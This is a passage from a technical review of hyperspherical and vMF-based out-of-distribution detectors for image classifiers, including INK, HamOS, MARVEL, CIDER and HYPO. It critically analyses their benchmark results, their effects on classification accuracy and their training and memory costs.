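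S(z) = τ log p(z) + τ log(C / Z_d(κ))

The last term is the same for every image, so any threshold on S accepts exactly the same images as some threshold on p(z).

Burapacheep and Li object that the energy score of Liu and colleagues, which uses ordinary logits, need not reflect the likelihood, because training on class probabilities does not determine the likelihood. Logits on the sphere are more constrained, because no cosine can exceed 1. The objection still applies in part, since inputs A and B from the first section have the same training loss despite very different densities.

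The theorem also does not show that real embeddings follow the assumed mixture. The training temperature gives κ = 10, far below the concentration of trained classes, so at that temperature the score is the exact likelihood under a mixture whose classes are much more spread out than the real ones.

### When the sum and the largest cosine disagree

The largest cosine depends only on the nearest prototype, but the sum also includes the other classes, which can reverse the ranking of inputs. The table shows two inputs with κ = 10.

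| Input | Cosine to first prototype | Cosine to second prototype | Largest cosine | Sum of exponentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near one class | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 2,982 |
| Between two classes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3,616 |

The first input scores as more familiar under the largest cosine, but the second does under the sum. If the second input is a fox that resembles both cats and dogs, using the sum makes it harder to flag as out-of-distribution.

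An input can have a cosine of 0.75 to both prototypes only if they are less than 83 degrees apart. If the prototypes are at right angles, an input midway between them has a cosine of at most 0.707 to each, and the sum is about 2,355. The first input then looks more familiar under both scores. Spreading the prototypes apart removes this reversal, but others remain. For example, an image with cosines of 0.75 and 0 has a sum of 1,809, still below the midpoint's 2,355. INK omits the dispersion loss, so similar classes may stay close enough for such reversals.

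The temperature also limits the disagreement, because S is at least the largest cosine and exceeds it by at most τ log C. At τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.07 for two classes and 0.69 for a thousand. Burapacheep and Li use τ = 0.05 at test time, which halves the bound. With the same prototypes, the first input in the table then has S = 0.800 and the second 0.785, so the reversal disappears.

They chose τ = 0.05 by adding speckle noise to training images and treating the noisy images as OOD. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, the best test temperature was close to the training temperature of 0.1. Strictly speaking, a score with τ = 0.05 is the likelihood under a different mixture, with κ = 20. The best-fitting κ for an average cosine of 0.9 in 128 dimensions is 600. At that value, the sum and the largest cosine would rank almost all images in the same order.

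### INK against energy, KNN+ and CIDER

The table gives AUROC in percent, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. The near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K come only from NINCO. OpenOOD also uses the harder SSB-hard, so the ImageNet-1K near-OOD figures here are not comparable with OpenOOD's near-OOD averages.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
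| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 85.25 | 79.95 | 73.96 | 77.56 |
| Energy score | 89.92 | 79.70 | 77.20 | 79.39 |
| KNN+ | 92.50 | 84.15 | 83.78 | 79.70 |
| CIDER | 92.00 | 82.36 | 82.77 | 78.20 |
| INK | 96.78 | 86.42 | 85.30 | 79.27 |

INK did best on both ImageNet-1K tests. Its FPR95 on the far-OOD images was 15.3%, compared with 21.9% for KNN+ and 24.2% for CIDER. More than half of its lead over KNN+ comes from texture images, of which INK wrongly accepted 7.5% and KNN+ wrongly accepted 19.9%. KNN+ had a slightly lower FPR95 than INK on OpenImage-O, a set of varied web photographs.

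On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, KNN+ and the energy score were marginally better than INK. Like the earlier hyperspherical methods, INK was weak on CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 74.4%, compared with 75.9% for softmax confidence. With a vision transformer on ImageNet-1K, CIDER beat INK by less than a point on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The Mahalanobis distance on an ordinarily trained transformer beat both methods.

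None of these comparisons changes only the score. The energy score used an ordinary Torchvision network, whereas the INK network began with SupCon training and was then fine-tuned for 100 epochs with the vMF loss. CIDER's training adds the dispersion loss. SIREN's density score performed worse than nearest neighbours on the same network, but it takes the highest class density instead of the sum. The source of INK's gain on ImageNet-1K is therefore uncertain.

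INK more clearly reduces computation. A nearest-neighbour search through all 1.2 million ImageNet embeddings took 336 microseconds per image, and INK took 0.27. Searching only 1% of the embeddings took 3.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the several milliseconds that Sun and colleagues measured for processing an image. INK also needs only the class prototypes at test time, which helps if privacy rules prevent a developer from keeping features of the training images.

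### Generating outliers between the classes

A density estimate can also help during training by marking the regions that known classes occupy. HamOS, the method introduced in Li and Zhang (2025), *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generates artificial outliers outside these regions and trains the network to treat them as unfamiliar. These outliers are points on the sphere of normalised projection-head outputs, so HamOS needs neither outlier images nor an image generator.

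1. For each class, HamOS finds the four classes with the nearest prototypes. It starts one chain of points at the midpoint between the class and each of these neighbours.
2. It rates a point by its distance to the k-th nearest training embedding in each of the two classes, averaged over the two. On the CIFAR datasets k is 200. A larger average means a more OOD-like point.
3. It gives the point a random momentum and moves it over the sphere in three steps, while a force pushes it towards higher ratings.
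4. It accepts or rejects the new position, then repeats the move from there. Five rounds give a series of outliers for each chain.

Steps 3 and 4 are Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that imitates a moving particle. The particle's total energy is

H(z, q) = −log R(z) + ‖q‖²/2

where R is the rating, z the position and q the momentum. HamOS accepts a move with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)). An exact simulation would keep H constant, so most moves pass this test even when they are long.

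The vMF distribution enters through a second test. HamOS estimates the density of each class by placing a vMF distribution with κ = 2 on every stored embedding z_i and averaging them:

p_c(z) = (1/n) Σ_i Z_d(κ) exp(κ z_i · z)

It rejects a point if its highest class density is more than e^0.1 (about 1.11) times that of the starting midpoint. With κ = 2, the cosine similarity to a class can therefore rise by only about 0.05. The vMF density keeps outliers away from the known classes, while the nearest-neighbour distances guide the sampling.

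With the published settings, the outliers may end up far from the gap between the two classes. A random momentum in 128 dimensions has a length of about 11, so a step of size 0.1 moves the point about 65 degrees. Unless the code shortens the momentum, three steps would move the point almost to the opposite side of the sphere.

### How the outliers enter the loss

HamOS adds three losses: ordinary cross-entropy on a separate classification head, CIDER's losses on the projection head, and an outlier loss with a weight of 0.1. For M outliers, Li and Zhang print the outlier loss as

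L_out = (1/M) Σ_i (1/C) Σ_j log P(j | z_i)

where P is the usual softmax of scaled cosines. They want no class to claim an outlier, but minimising this formula does the opposite. With two classes, equal probabilities give −0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give −2.31, which is lower. Spreading the probability evenly requires the opposite sign, and the code presumably uses it.

With that sign, an outlier midway between cat and dog has a high loss in a ten-class problem, because the other eight classes get almost no probability. Training can lower the loss by moving the cat and dog prototypes away from the outlier. No image produced the outlier, so the gradient can probably reach the network only through the current batch's contribution to the prototypes, as it does with CIDER's dispersion loss. The loss depends only on class probabilities, so it does not directly require a low vMF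 density at the outlier.

### Results and cost of HamOS

Li and Zhang fine-tuned already trained classifiers for 20 epochs with each method. VOS and NPOS also train on artificial outliers. VOS draws them from Gaussians fitted to the classes, while NPOS adds Gaussian noise to training embeddings that lie far from their neighbours. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, averaged over far-OOD sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
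| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIDER | 16.3 / 95.8 | 49.6 / 81.8 | 46.3 / 84.9 |
| PALM | 32.3 / 90.5 | 55.1 / 80.0 | 45.6 / 86.5 |
| VOS | 42.4 / 91.4 | 58.6 / 81.4 | 46.0 / 87.9 |
| NPOS | 14.4 / 96.6 | 51.4 / 81.0 | 50.4 / 83.5 |
| HamOS | 10.5 / 97.1 | 46.7 / 83.6 | 44.6 / 88.6 |

The reported FPR95 improvements for HamOS, 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100, are relative reductions, equal to 3.9 and 3.0 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 gain is several times the variation between runs, but the CIFAR-100 gain is only about twice that variation. On ImageNet-1K, HamOS is one point better than PALM.

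PALM's poor results on the CIFAR datasets don't contradict its earlier success, because Lu and colleagues trained it for much longer. Its prototypes update slowly and may not have time to converge in 20 epochs.

On CIFAR-10, HamOS moved OOD images farther from the known classes than CIDER did, without spreading the classes farther apart. The average OOD image was 79 degrees from its nearest prototype under HamOS and 59 degrees under CIDER. The prototypes of different classes were closer together under HamOS, averaging 86 degrees apart compared with 96 under CIDER, and the classes were equally compact under both methods. Wide dispersion is evidently not the only way to separate OOD images from known classes.

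On near-OOD images, HamOS outperformed all the methods compared when CIFAR-10 was the ID data, but no method was best throughout with CIFAR-100. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes more computation than adding Gaussian noise, but Li and Zhang report that HamOS takes about as long as VOS and NPOS, and less time than NPOS on ImageNet-1K. Detection uses an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, so the outliers add no computation at test time.

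### Likelihood when some classes are rare

INK's proof assumes that all classes are equally common. When they aren't, Burapacheep and Li multiply each exponential in the sum by its class's share of the data, which makes the score equivalent to the likelihood again. But likelihood is a doubtful measure of an image's familiarity when some classes are rare.

Suppose one disease has 50 times as many training images as another. At τ = 0.1, the weights lower the score of the rare disease by 0.39 relative to the common one. An image with a cosine of 0.90 to the rare disease's prototype then scores no higher than an image with a cosine of 0.51 to the common one, so the detector would tend to flag images of rare but known diseases as out-of-distribution. In Burapacheep and Li's experiments, some classes had half as many images as others, which shifts the score by only 0.07. Their method beat ASH in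 these tests, but they did not compare the weighted sum with the unweighted one.

### Logits from the log-partition function

*MARVEL* addresses a 50:1 imbalance in three sets of medical images: retinas, skin lesions and colorectal tissue. Its classifier starts from another way of writing the vMF density,

p(z) = exp( η · z − A(η) ), with η = κμ and A(η) = −log Z_d(‖η‖)

A is the log-partition function, which makes the density integrate to one. The logit of class c is the change in A when the image's embedding is added to η:

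f_c = A(κ_c μ_c + z) − A(κ_c μ_c) = log [ Z_d(κ_c) / Z_d(‖κ_c μ_c + z‖) ]

If z points in the class's direction, the sum κ_c μ_c + z is longer and the logit is higher. The formula is less new than *MARVEL* suggests, because the same ratio appears in Scott and colleagues' loss as the average of exp(u · z) over random directions u from the class's vMF distribution.

The table gives the logit in three dimensions, where Z_d has a simple form.

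| Concentration | Cosine −1 | Cosine −0.5 | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ = 2 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| κ = 20 | −0.95 | −0.46 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| κ → ∞ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For κ = 2, each equal increase in the cosine adds slightly less to the logit than the last, so the logit is a curved function of the cosine. *MARVEL* attributes its non-linear class boundaries to small values of κ, but the values must also differ between classes. If two classes have the same κ, their logits are equal exactly where their cosines are equal, and the boundary lies halfway between the prototypes, as in a cosine classifier. An ordinary vMF classifier with a separate κ per class can shift this boundary towards one class, but the boundary remains a flat cut through the sphere, whereas the new logits can bend it.

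The paper proves that the logit tends to μ_c · z as κ grows. In that limit, the classifier becomes a cosine classifier with a scale of 1, which earlier work on cosine classifiers found too small. For unit-length embeddings, the logits given by the paper's formula always lie between −1 and 1. With 16 retinal diseases and one extra class for outliers, no class could then have a probability above 32%. The code may add a scale that the formula omits.

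### What the vMF part of MARVEL contributes

In the complete system, three of these classifiers share one encoder, and two train with margins that favour rare classes. Each classifier has an extra class for outliers, and a separate linear layer, the outlier expert, learns to distinguish medical training images from outliers. The outliers are real photographs from ImageNet. The OOD score averages the classifiers' outlier probabilities with the outlier expert's, so it is not a vMF density.

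The ablation results show the AUROC, in percent, after changing one part at a time.

| Version | Retinas | Skin lesions | Colorectal tissue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear classifiers | 78.3 | 73.4 | 85.6 |
| Cosine classifiers | 79.1 | 72.7 | 86.9 |
| Ordinary vMF classifiers | 83.0 | 81.6 | 88.9 |
| New vMF classifiers | 91.4 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| New vMF classifiers, no outlier expert | 79.6 | 74.8 | 80.3 |

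Replacing the ordinary vMF classifiers with the new ones raised the AUROC by 8.4 points on retinas and 4.3 on skin lesions. The 0.2-point gain on colorectal tissue is too small to be meaningful, because what appears to be the same full system scored up to 2.7 points differently elsewhere in the ablation. Removing the outlier expert lowered the AUROC by about 9 to 11 points, so learning from real outliers contributed at least as much as the new classifiers.

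It is also unclear whether curved boundaries cause the gain from the new logits. *MARVEL* describes ordinary vMF classifiers as functionally equivalent to cosine classifiers, yet the vMF classifiers score 2 to 9 points higher. Some other difference, perhaps the scale of the logits, must have affected the results. The paper does not test the new logits with one shared κ, which would separate the two explanations.

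The paper compares different OOD scores within the same framework, which INK's paper did not. An energy score beat nearest neighbours by 13 to 18 points of AUROC on the three datasets, and the probability-based score beat the energy score by another 2 to 7 points. However, training on outliers shapes the logits directly, so this advantage over nearest neighbours may not carry over to networks trained only on ID images.

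The full system averaged AUROCs of 91.1% on retinas, 87.2% on skin lesions and 90.5% on colorectal tissue. The abstract's largest claim, a 36.9-point reduction in FPR95 on colorectal tissue, is relative to a method called EAT. The reduction is 15.6 points relative to COCL, another method in the comparison.

These averages include everyday photographs, images from other medical devices, and blurred or noisy versions of the ID images. The blurred and noisy images would not count as OOD under the definition used here, because they still show trained classes. For diseases or tissues absent from training, the AUROC was 59.9% on retinas, 54.0% on skin lesions and 69.2% on colorectal tissue. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the system wrongly accepted 84% to 95% of these new cases.

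## Effects on classification accuracy, measured from 2019 to 2026

Most hyperspherical detectors require changes to how the classifier is trained, which can raise or lower its in-distribution (ID) accuracy, the share of ID test images it classifies correctly. Post-hoc detectors do not affect ID accuracy because they leave the classifier unchanged.

The reported effects of cosine and vMF training on CIFAR-100 accuracy range from a loss of 2.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. The networks, training lengths and ways of measuring accuracy also vary, which could account for much of that range.

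### Results on CIFAR-100

The table gives ID accuracy in percent. Ordinary training means cross-entropy on unnormalised logits. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a trained network's frozen embeddings.

| Comparison | Network and training | Classifier tested | Ordinary training | New training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Techapanurak and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 200 epochs | output layer, five runs | 81.04 | 78.53 (scaled cosine) |
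| Techapanurak and colleagues | DenseNet, 300 epochs | output layer, five runs | 76.97 | 75.65 (scaled cosine) |
| Scott and colleagues | every loss tuned in the same way | output layer, five runs | 69.21 | 70.57 (cosine), 69.08 (ArcFace), 69.94 (vMF) |
| Ming and colleagues | ResNet-34, 200 epochs (ordinary) or 500 (CIDER) | output layer (ordinary) or linear probe (CIDER) | 74.59 | 75.35 (CIDER) |
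| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, 100 epochs by default | output layer, three runs | 77.25 | 74.46 (Generalized ODIN), 76.34 (LogitNorm) |

The scaled cosine detector of 2019 classified images less accurately than the ordinary network. With the Wide ResNet, it misclassified about 250 more of the 10,000 test images (about 2.5 percentage points), a difference several times the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only 0.27 points with the Wide ResNet and 0.19 with DenseNet.

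Techapanurak and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot accept this loss use the cosine network only to detect OOD images and classify with an ordinary network. This preserves accuracy but requires training and storing two networks. Every accepted image also passes through both, so the method loses one of its advantages, the need for only a single forward pass.

### Tuning every loss in the same way

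New losses often look better than they are because their developers tune them more carefully than the baseline. To avoid this, Scott and colleagues searched for good settings for every loss on every dataset. They used validation images to choose the best settings, then trained five networks with them.

On CIFAR-100, classifiers trained with the cosine loss were 1.4 points more accurate than those trained with ordinary softmax, and those trained with the vMF loss were 0.7 points more accurate. Both gains are small but probably real, since each is between two and three times its standard error. ArcFace, which adds a margin to the cosine loss, was 0.1 points less accurate than softmax. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies for all four losses were within 0.2 points of one another.

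Scott and colleagues conclude that no loss is best everywhere and that the large gains reported for new losses often vanish in controlled comparisons. Their results support this better than their claim that spherical losses outperform softmax on all four of their classification datasets. On CIFAR-10, the cosine and vMF losses scored slightly lower than softmax, and ArcFace scored only 0.02 points higher.

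This experiment is good evidence that normalising embeddings doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But all of its CIFAR-100 networks scored about 70%, well below the 77% of OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-18, so the result may not hold for stronger networks. The experiment also didn't test OOD detection, so it doesn't show whether the settings that give the best accuracy also give good detection.

### CIDER's gain of 0.76 points

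Ming and colleagues report that CIDER is 0.76 percentage points more accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, and attribute the gain to better embeddings. On CIFAR-10 the reported gain is 0.37 points (94.58% against 94.21%). The CIDER networks had several other advantages that could explain differences of this size.

CIDER received more training than the ordinary network. It trained for 500 epochs with two altered views of each image, so it processed every CIFAR-100 training image 1,000 times. The ordinary network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 100 on CIFAR-10. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may have widened this gap. Lu and colleagues, who report the same softmax-confidence results on each OOD dataset, describe cutting the rate tenfold at epochs 50, 75 and 90. If the ordinary network followed this schedule, the last 110 of its 200 epochs ran at a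 thousandth of the starting rate and probably changed it very little.

However, longer training does not guarantee higher accuracy. Ming and colleagues trained a network for 500 epochs with both cross-entropy and SimCLR's loss, and it reached 73.54% accuracy, about one percentage point below the ordinary network.

The classifiers were also trained differently. The ordinary network learned its output layer together with its features, while CIDER's linear probe was trained on fixed features. The probe uses the encoder output instead of the smaller projection-head output on which CIDER's losses act. Training a linear probe on each network's fixed features would remove this difference between the classifiers.

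SupCon is a fairer comparison because it was trained for as long as CIDER and used the same kind of probe. It reached 75.11%, only 0.24 points below CIDER, so most of the reported gain over cross-entropy is not specific to CIDER.

### A weak baseline

The ordinary ResNet-34 in the CIDER paper was also unusually weak. Its accuracy of 74.59% is 2.7 points below that of OpenOOD's ordinary ResNet-18, which is smaller and trained for half as many epochs. This gap is more than three times CIDER's reported gain. One possible reason for it is that OpenOOD used five times as much weight decay, which limits overfitting.

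Generalized ODIN reached almost the same accuracy in both comparisons, 74.92% in Ming and colleagues' experiments and 74.46% in OpenOOD. It beat cross-entropy by 0.3 points in the first but trailed it by 2.8 in the second, mainly because the cross-entropy baseline was much more accurate in OpenOOD.

The pattern extends to the other cosine classifiers. The next table orders them by the accuracy of the ordinary network they were compared with.

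| Comparison | Accuracy of ordinary network | Change with cosine classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scott and colleagues, cosine loss | 69.21 | +1.36 |
| Ming and colleagues, Generalized ODIN | 74.59 | +0.33 |
| Techapanurak and colleagues, DenseNet | 76.97 | −1.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Generalized ODIN | 77.25 | −2.79 |
| Techapanurak and colleagues, Wide ResNet | 81.04 | −2.51 |

Cosine classifiers were more accurate than the two weakest baselines and less accurate than the three strongest. Five results from different networks and methods can't establish a rule, and some of this pattern is expected because a better baseline is harder to beat. Still, it gives reason to doubt that CIDER would still improve accuracy over a well-trained ordinary network.

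OpenOOD reports detection results for CIDER but no classification accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that CIDER trains the network without a final linear classifier and that the official code does not include the accuracy evaluation. OpenOOD's results therefore don't show whether CIDER's gains and losses in detection come with a change in the same networks' classification accuracy.

PALM's results have similar limits. Lu and colleagues show its CIFAR-100 accuracy in a chart and describe it as better than or competitive with that of the other methods. They too used linear probes for SupCon, CIDER and PALM, and trained the contrastive networks longer than the ordinary network.

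### Accuracy losses in OpenOOD

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Generalized ODIN reduced accuracy on every benchmark, by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.8 on CIFAR-100, 1.8 on ImageNet-200 and 1.3 on ImageNet-1K. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits instead of the embedding, reduced accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet-200 but raised it by 0.3 on ImageNet-1K.

CSI reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly four points below cross-entropy, and 61.6% on CIFAR-100, almost 16 points below. CSI's training to recognise rotations is unlikely to be the main cause, because another method that adds this task to an ordinary classifier reached 76.0% on CIFAR-100. CSI may have needed longer training, which generally helps contrastive methods.

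Other training methods for out-of-distribution detection can also reduce accuracy. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 results, all eight methods that change the training without using outlier images were less accurate than cross-entropy, by between 0.05 and 15.7 points. But Zhang and colleagues found that training with AugMix, which alters the training images, raised ImageNet-1K accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6% and improved both near-OOD and far-OOD detection with softmax confidence.

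### Why accuracy might fall

If the scale of a cosine classifier is too small, its training loss stays high however good the embeddings are. Scott and colleagues compared several fixed scales with a learned one and found that, on CIFAR-100, the learned scale did at least as well for all three spherical losses. Learning the scale can therefore avoid a bad choice. The 2019 detector and Generalized ODIN both learn to set the scale for each image, so a badly chosen scale is not an obvious explanation for their loss of accuracy.

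In a classifier without biases, discarding the length of an embedding doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so it can affect accuracy only through training. Discarding the lengths of the class weights can change the ranking. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has a cosine of 0.5 with a class weight of length 2, and a cosine of 0.8 with one of length 1. The ordinary logits are 1.0 and 0.8, so an ordinary classifier chooses the first class, but a cosine classifier chooses the second. A cosine classifier can't use weight lengths or biases to favour some classes over others, as an ordinary classifier can. None of these comparisons isolates the resulting loss of accuracy.

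When Ming and colleagues added the dispersion loss, which forces classes apart, to the compactness loss on CIFAR-100, accuracy barely changed. Forcing classes apart might have lowered accuracy by making the network treat similar classes as if they had little in common.

Scott and colleagues cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues, which found that networks that separate their training classes more strongly can learn features that work less well for new tasks. The likely reason is that these networks discard variation within a class that would help relate it to other classes. This loss may also explain CIDER's weakness on near-OOD images. It would not show up in ID accuracy, because the network can tell the trained classes apart without the discarded detail.

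### Why accuracy might rise

When the loss does not depend on embedding length, the network cannot reduce it by lengthening embeddings and has to bring the directions of embeddings in the same class closer together. Scott and colleagues argue that this helps the classifier generalise to new images.

The evidence suggests that tighter classes sometimes, but not always, come with higher accuracy. In three-dimensional embeddings of handwritten digits, the spherical losses produced a smaller angular spread within classes than softmax did and were slightly more accurate. ArcFace, whose margin is designed to tighten classes further, had a smaller spread than the plain cosine loss on the digits but was 1.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

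### Known objects in unfamiliar styles

A classifier may also have to recognise its trained classes in images that look different from the training data, such as a drawing of a dog. In *HYPO*, Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024) tested whether hyperspherical training helps with this task, which they call OOD generalization. Under the definition used for detection, however, these images are ID because their classes are known.

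HYPO is trained much like CIDER, with one loss for compactness and another for separating the prototypes. At test time the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest prototype, so it doesn't need a linear probe.

Bai and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption. HYPO was more accurate than cross-entropy on all of them. The table shows some of the results in percent.

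| Corruption | Cross-entropy | HYPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 78.09 | 85.21 |
| Zoom blur | 88.47 | 93.28 |
| Impulse noise | 83.60 | 87.54 |
| Frost | 90.33 | 92.28 |
| Fog | 94.45 | 94.57 |
| Brightness | 94.83 | 94.87 |

The gains were large for corruptions that greatly reduced the ordinary network's accuracy, and almost zero for fog and changed brightness. Accuracy on those milder corruptions is about what a ResNet-18 usually reaches on clean CIFAR-10 images. Classifying by the nearest prototype therefore seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all on nearly clean images, at least with ten classes.

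To test larger changes of style, Bai and colleagues used datasets that show the same classes in four sources or styles. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on three of the four and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each in turn. For these experiments they also changed the loss to push apart images of different classes that share a style, such as a painted dog and a painted elephant.

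| Collection | Ordinary training | HYPO | Best other method in the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 85.5 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| Office-Home | 67.6 | 71.7 | 70.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.2 | 79.0 |

HYPO had the highest accuracy on PACS and Office-Home. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, its gain over ordinary training was less than twice the standard error, and several other methods did better.

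Bai and colleagues also prove that gathering images around their prototypes limits how much a class can differ between training styles. The proof measures how far the embeddings from one style would have to move, along any given direction, to match those from another. For C classes and E training styles, it shows that this distance is at most

10 (C E γ)^(1/3)

where 1 − γ is the average cosine between an image and its prototype. But the distance can never exceed 2 on a unit sphere. With seven classes and three training styles, as in PACS, the bound falls below 2 only if the average cosine exceeds 0.9996, an angle of about 1.6 degrees. CIDER's average angle on CIFAR-10 was 21 degrees. The theorem is therefore too loose to explain HYPO's results, although its general idea may be right.

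These are the most favourable accuracy results for this kind of training. They are also relevant to full-spectrum detection, in which a detector must accept known objects in new styles. If the embeddings of painted and photographed dogs lie close together, a distance score should be more likely to accept both. This benefit for detection is still a prediction, because Bai and colleagues' main experiments measure only classification.

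### Training time

Lu and colleagues measured the time per epoch for four kinds of training, using a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with one GPU. Multiplying each time by the number of epochs gives a rough total training time.

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Approximate total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 12.3 | 200 | 41 minutes |
| SupCon | 19.2 | 500 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| PALM | 19.9 | 500 | 2 hours 46 minutes |
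| CIDER | 23.7 | 500 | 3 hours 17 minutes |

CIDER takes nearly five times as long as ordinary training in this comparison, and PALM takes four times as long. The difference comes more from the number of epochs than from the time each one takes. Both methods are more practical for fine-tuning an existing network, where training the last part for ten epochs was enough to improve detection on ImageNet-100.

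CIDER, PALM and SupCon also need a second training stage if the developer wants a linear classifier. This stage is small, since a classifier for a hundred classes on a ResNet-34's 512 features has about 51,000 weights, compared with 21.6 million parameters in the network. HYPO's use of prototypes suggests that some developers could skip this stage.

The vMF loss of Scott and colleagues requires extra computation because it draws random directions for each image during both training and testing, but they report that this adds little overhead.

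### Stored embeddings

Prototypes take up very little memory. Lu and colleagues report that PALM's 600 prototypes increase a ResNet-34 from 21.60 to 21.91 million parameters, and that CIDER's 100 increase it to 21.65 million. These figures match prototypes of 512 numbers each, but PALM's prototypes lie in the 128-dimensional space of the projection head, so the true increase should be about a quarter as large.

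Nearest-neighbour scoring needs much more storage. Storing a 512-number embedding for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images takes 25.6 million numbers, more than the whole network. ImageNet's 1.2 million images and a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features require about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping only 1% of the embeddings, as Sun and colleagues did with little loss in detection performance, reduces this to 0.1 gigabytes.

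The Mahalanobis distance does not require storing individual images. With 512 features, its covariance matrix contains about 262,000 numbers, regardless of the number of training images. On CIFAR-100, PALM had a slightly higher AUROC with this distance than with nearest neighbours, so the larger memory use of nearest neighbours is not always necessary.

### A matched comparison

None of these experiments measures both accuracy and detection in equally well-trained CIDER and cross-entropy networks. Scott and colleagues matched the tuning but did not study detection or CIDER. Zhang and colleagues tested detection under common conditions but could not report CIDER's accuracy.

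A matched comparison would use one network architecture and give each loss the same total computation rather than the same number of epochs, because CIDER processes two views of every image. Researchers would tune the learning rate, weight decay and temperature for each loss on the same validation images, apply the same image augmentations, and repeat the training several times. They would then train the same linear probe on both kinds of network, and test the ordinary network's output layer and CIDER's nearest-prototype classifier.

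Each trained network should also go through the near-OOD and far-OOD tests. Otherwise, a developer might tune one version of CIDER for accuracy and another for detection, and report the best result of each. A smaller version of the experiment would take little compute. Training a linear probe on CIDER networks from an OpenOOD run would supply the missing accuracy figures without retraining the networks.
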